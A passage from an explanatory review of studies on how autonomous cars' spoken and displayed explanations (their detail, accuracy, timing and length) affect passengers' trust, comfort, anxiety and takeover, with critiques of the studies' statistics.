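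Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that the braking message alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Students who heard both messages drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings. Students rated the car more highly when they heard a reason.

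This is the clearest sign in the driving research that people may dislike the explanation that serves them best, but the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers compared six measures of safe driving and found a difference in only one. If the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would still show a result this strong about 6% of the time. The result for feelings is also weaker than they report. Based on their test statistic, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time, not the less than 0.1% they give.

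### Detailed explanations and visible mistakes

Omeiza and colleagues tested how much detail passengers want. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each, and the car drove safely every time. On one ride the spoken explanations were vague, using "vehicle" for every car or bicycle and "traffic sign" for every traffic light. On the other two they were specific but included mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had mistakes in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24.

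On a scale from 1 to 7, passengers rated their safety at 4.89 with vague explanations, 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly all correct, and 3.86 when half were wrong. Hearing mistakes raised anxiety, which was 2.81, 2.79 and 3.93 in the same three conditions. The difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is far too small to support the claim in the paper's summary that vague explanations made people feel less safe. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), which also had 39 participants, specific explanations made more people think of taking over, although neither kind was clearly better for safety or anxiety.

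Kaufman and colleagues studied mistakes in explanations with a larger sample, showing 232 people short videos of simulated drives, each with three different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second explanation replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and the third also replaced "Braking" with "Merging right". The car drove correctly and in the same way in all three cases.

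| Response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence in the driving fell by another 0.45 points when the wrong explanation described an action that would have caused an accident. Watching the same drive three times probably made the mistakes stand out, so the effect on an ordinary ride may be smaller. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it doesn't show that a correct explanation is better than none.

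Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated good driving lower when the explanations were bad, but the reaction is reasonable. A passenger who hears "cyclist" and sees a pedestrian can't tell whether the car misidentified the pedestrian or only used the wrong word, and a perception error could matter at the next crossing.

Wrong explanations increased trust in the bail experiment and reduced it in the car, probably because passengers could check them against what they saw on the road. People judging a bail decision had nothing to check the explanation against, and neither does a user who reads that a post appeared because of past likes. Passengers are likely to notice when an explanation describes the scene wrongly, for example by mentioning a cyclist who isn't there. But if there is a cyclist, they can't tell whether the car slowed because of it, so they are likely to miss an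 explanation that gives the wrong reason.

### When to explain, and at what length

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Participants took four drives with unexpected events. On one drive they heard no explanation, on another they heard one seven seconds before the car acted, and on a third they heard one within a second after it acted. On the fourth, the car explained the action it planned and asked for permission.

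Trust ratings were highest when the car explained its action beforehand. They were no higher when it explained afterwards than when it gave no explanation, and average trust across the two drives with explanations was not significantly higher than in the drive without one. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concluded that "Explanations in and of themselves aren't necessarily good things," according to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers*. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between the drives. The drives contained different events, which may account for some of the difference in trust.

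When the car asked for permission, people had more control but considered it less intelligent than when it only announced its plan. On a questionnaire, they also trusted the car that asked permission less than the one that explained in advance, but when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the two about equally.

Self-driving cars often can't give seven seconds' notice. Alpamayo-R1 plans only about six seconds ahead, and in Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Yet people seem to want explanations most in emergencies. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a study on real roads in which passengers preferred explanations in risky traffic to continuous ones, and another that found the same preference for near-crashes. It also warns that constant explanations can overload drivers who are supposed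 to be watching the road.

The length of an explanation matters most when a person has to take over. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), 23 people played a game on a tablet in a simulated self-driving car until a beep told them to drive. They then had 15 seconds before the car reached a construction zone. In one version, a voice explained after the beep that a red car ahead was changing lanes erratically, that its driver might be ill or drunk, and that they had to take over. At an ordinary speaking pace, this 35-word message would last about 14 of the 15 seconds. In another version, the explanation came 15 seconds before the beep.

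Participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to a beep alone. But a driver who waits for the end of a long message loses time needed to look at the road, so a car maker would have to measure both how well people take over and what they prefer. A review cited by Wiehr and colleagues found that urgent handovers in 25 studies gave drivers an average of 6.4 seconds, enough to hear about 16 words if they did nothing but listen.

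A display can avoid some of this delay, though the best format seems to depend on the content. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) compared explanations with three levels of information. People were more satisfied with text or images alone at the two lower levels, and with images and speech together at the highest. Mental workload was highest at the middle level.

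### Real roads and live feeds

Most of the driving results come from simulators, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Du and colleagues told participants not to take control, Omeiza and colleagues gave them no way to do so, and Kaufman and colleagues showed participants a video and asked what they would do. None of these experiments measured whether an explanation leads passengers to intervene when they should.

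Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, used a mixed-reality display and real vehicles on the road. Showing passengers what the car perceived raised their ratings of trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental load, even when the display gave no reasons. This is good evidence that such displays reassure people in real traffic, but it doesn't show that the reassurance is justified, because some end-to-end models don't use the detected objects shown on the screen to plan the car's path.

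Researchers typically study recommendation explanations with surveys and controlled experiments, according to *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*. Mozilla's experiment with YouTube's buttons shows that outsiders can run a randomised trial on a live platform, but it tested user controls, not explanations. A platform could test explanations by showing some users the true reason for a recommendation, others a generic reason and the rest none. It could then ask all users in the trial to predict how removing a topic or a past like would change their feed, and compare their answers with what the ranker does. The trial would need to run for months, since people who see the same kind of explanation every day may learn to spot its mistakes or stop reading it.
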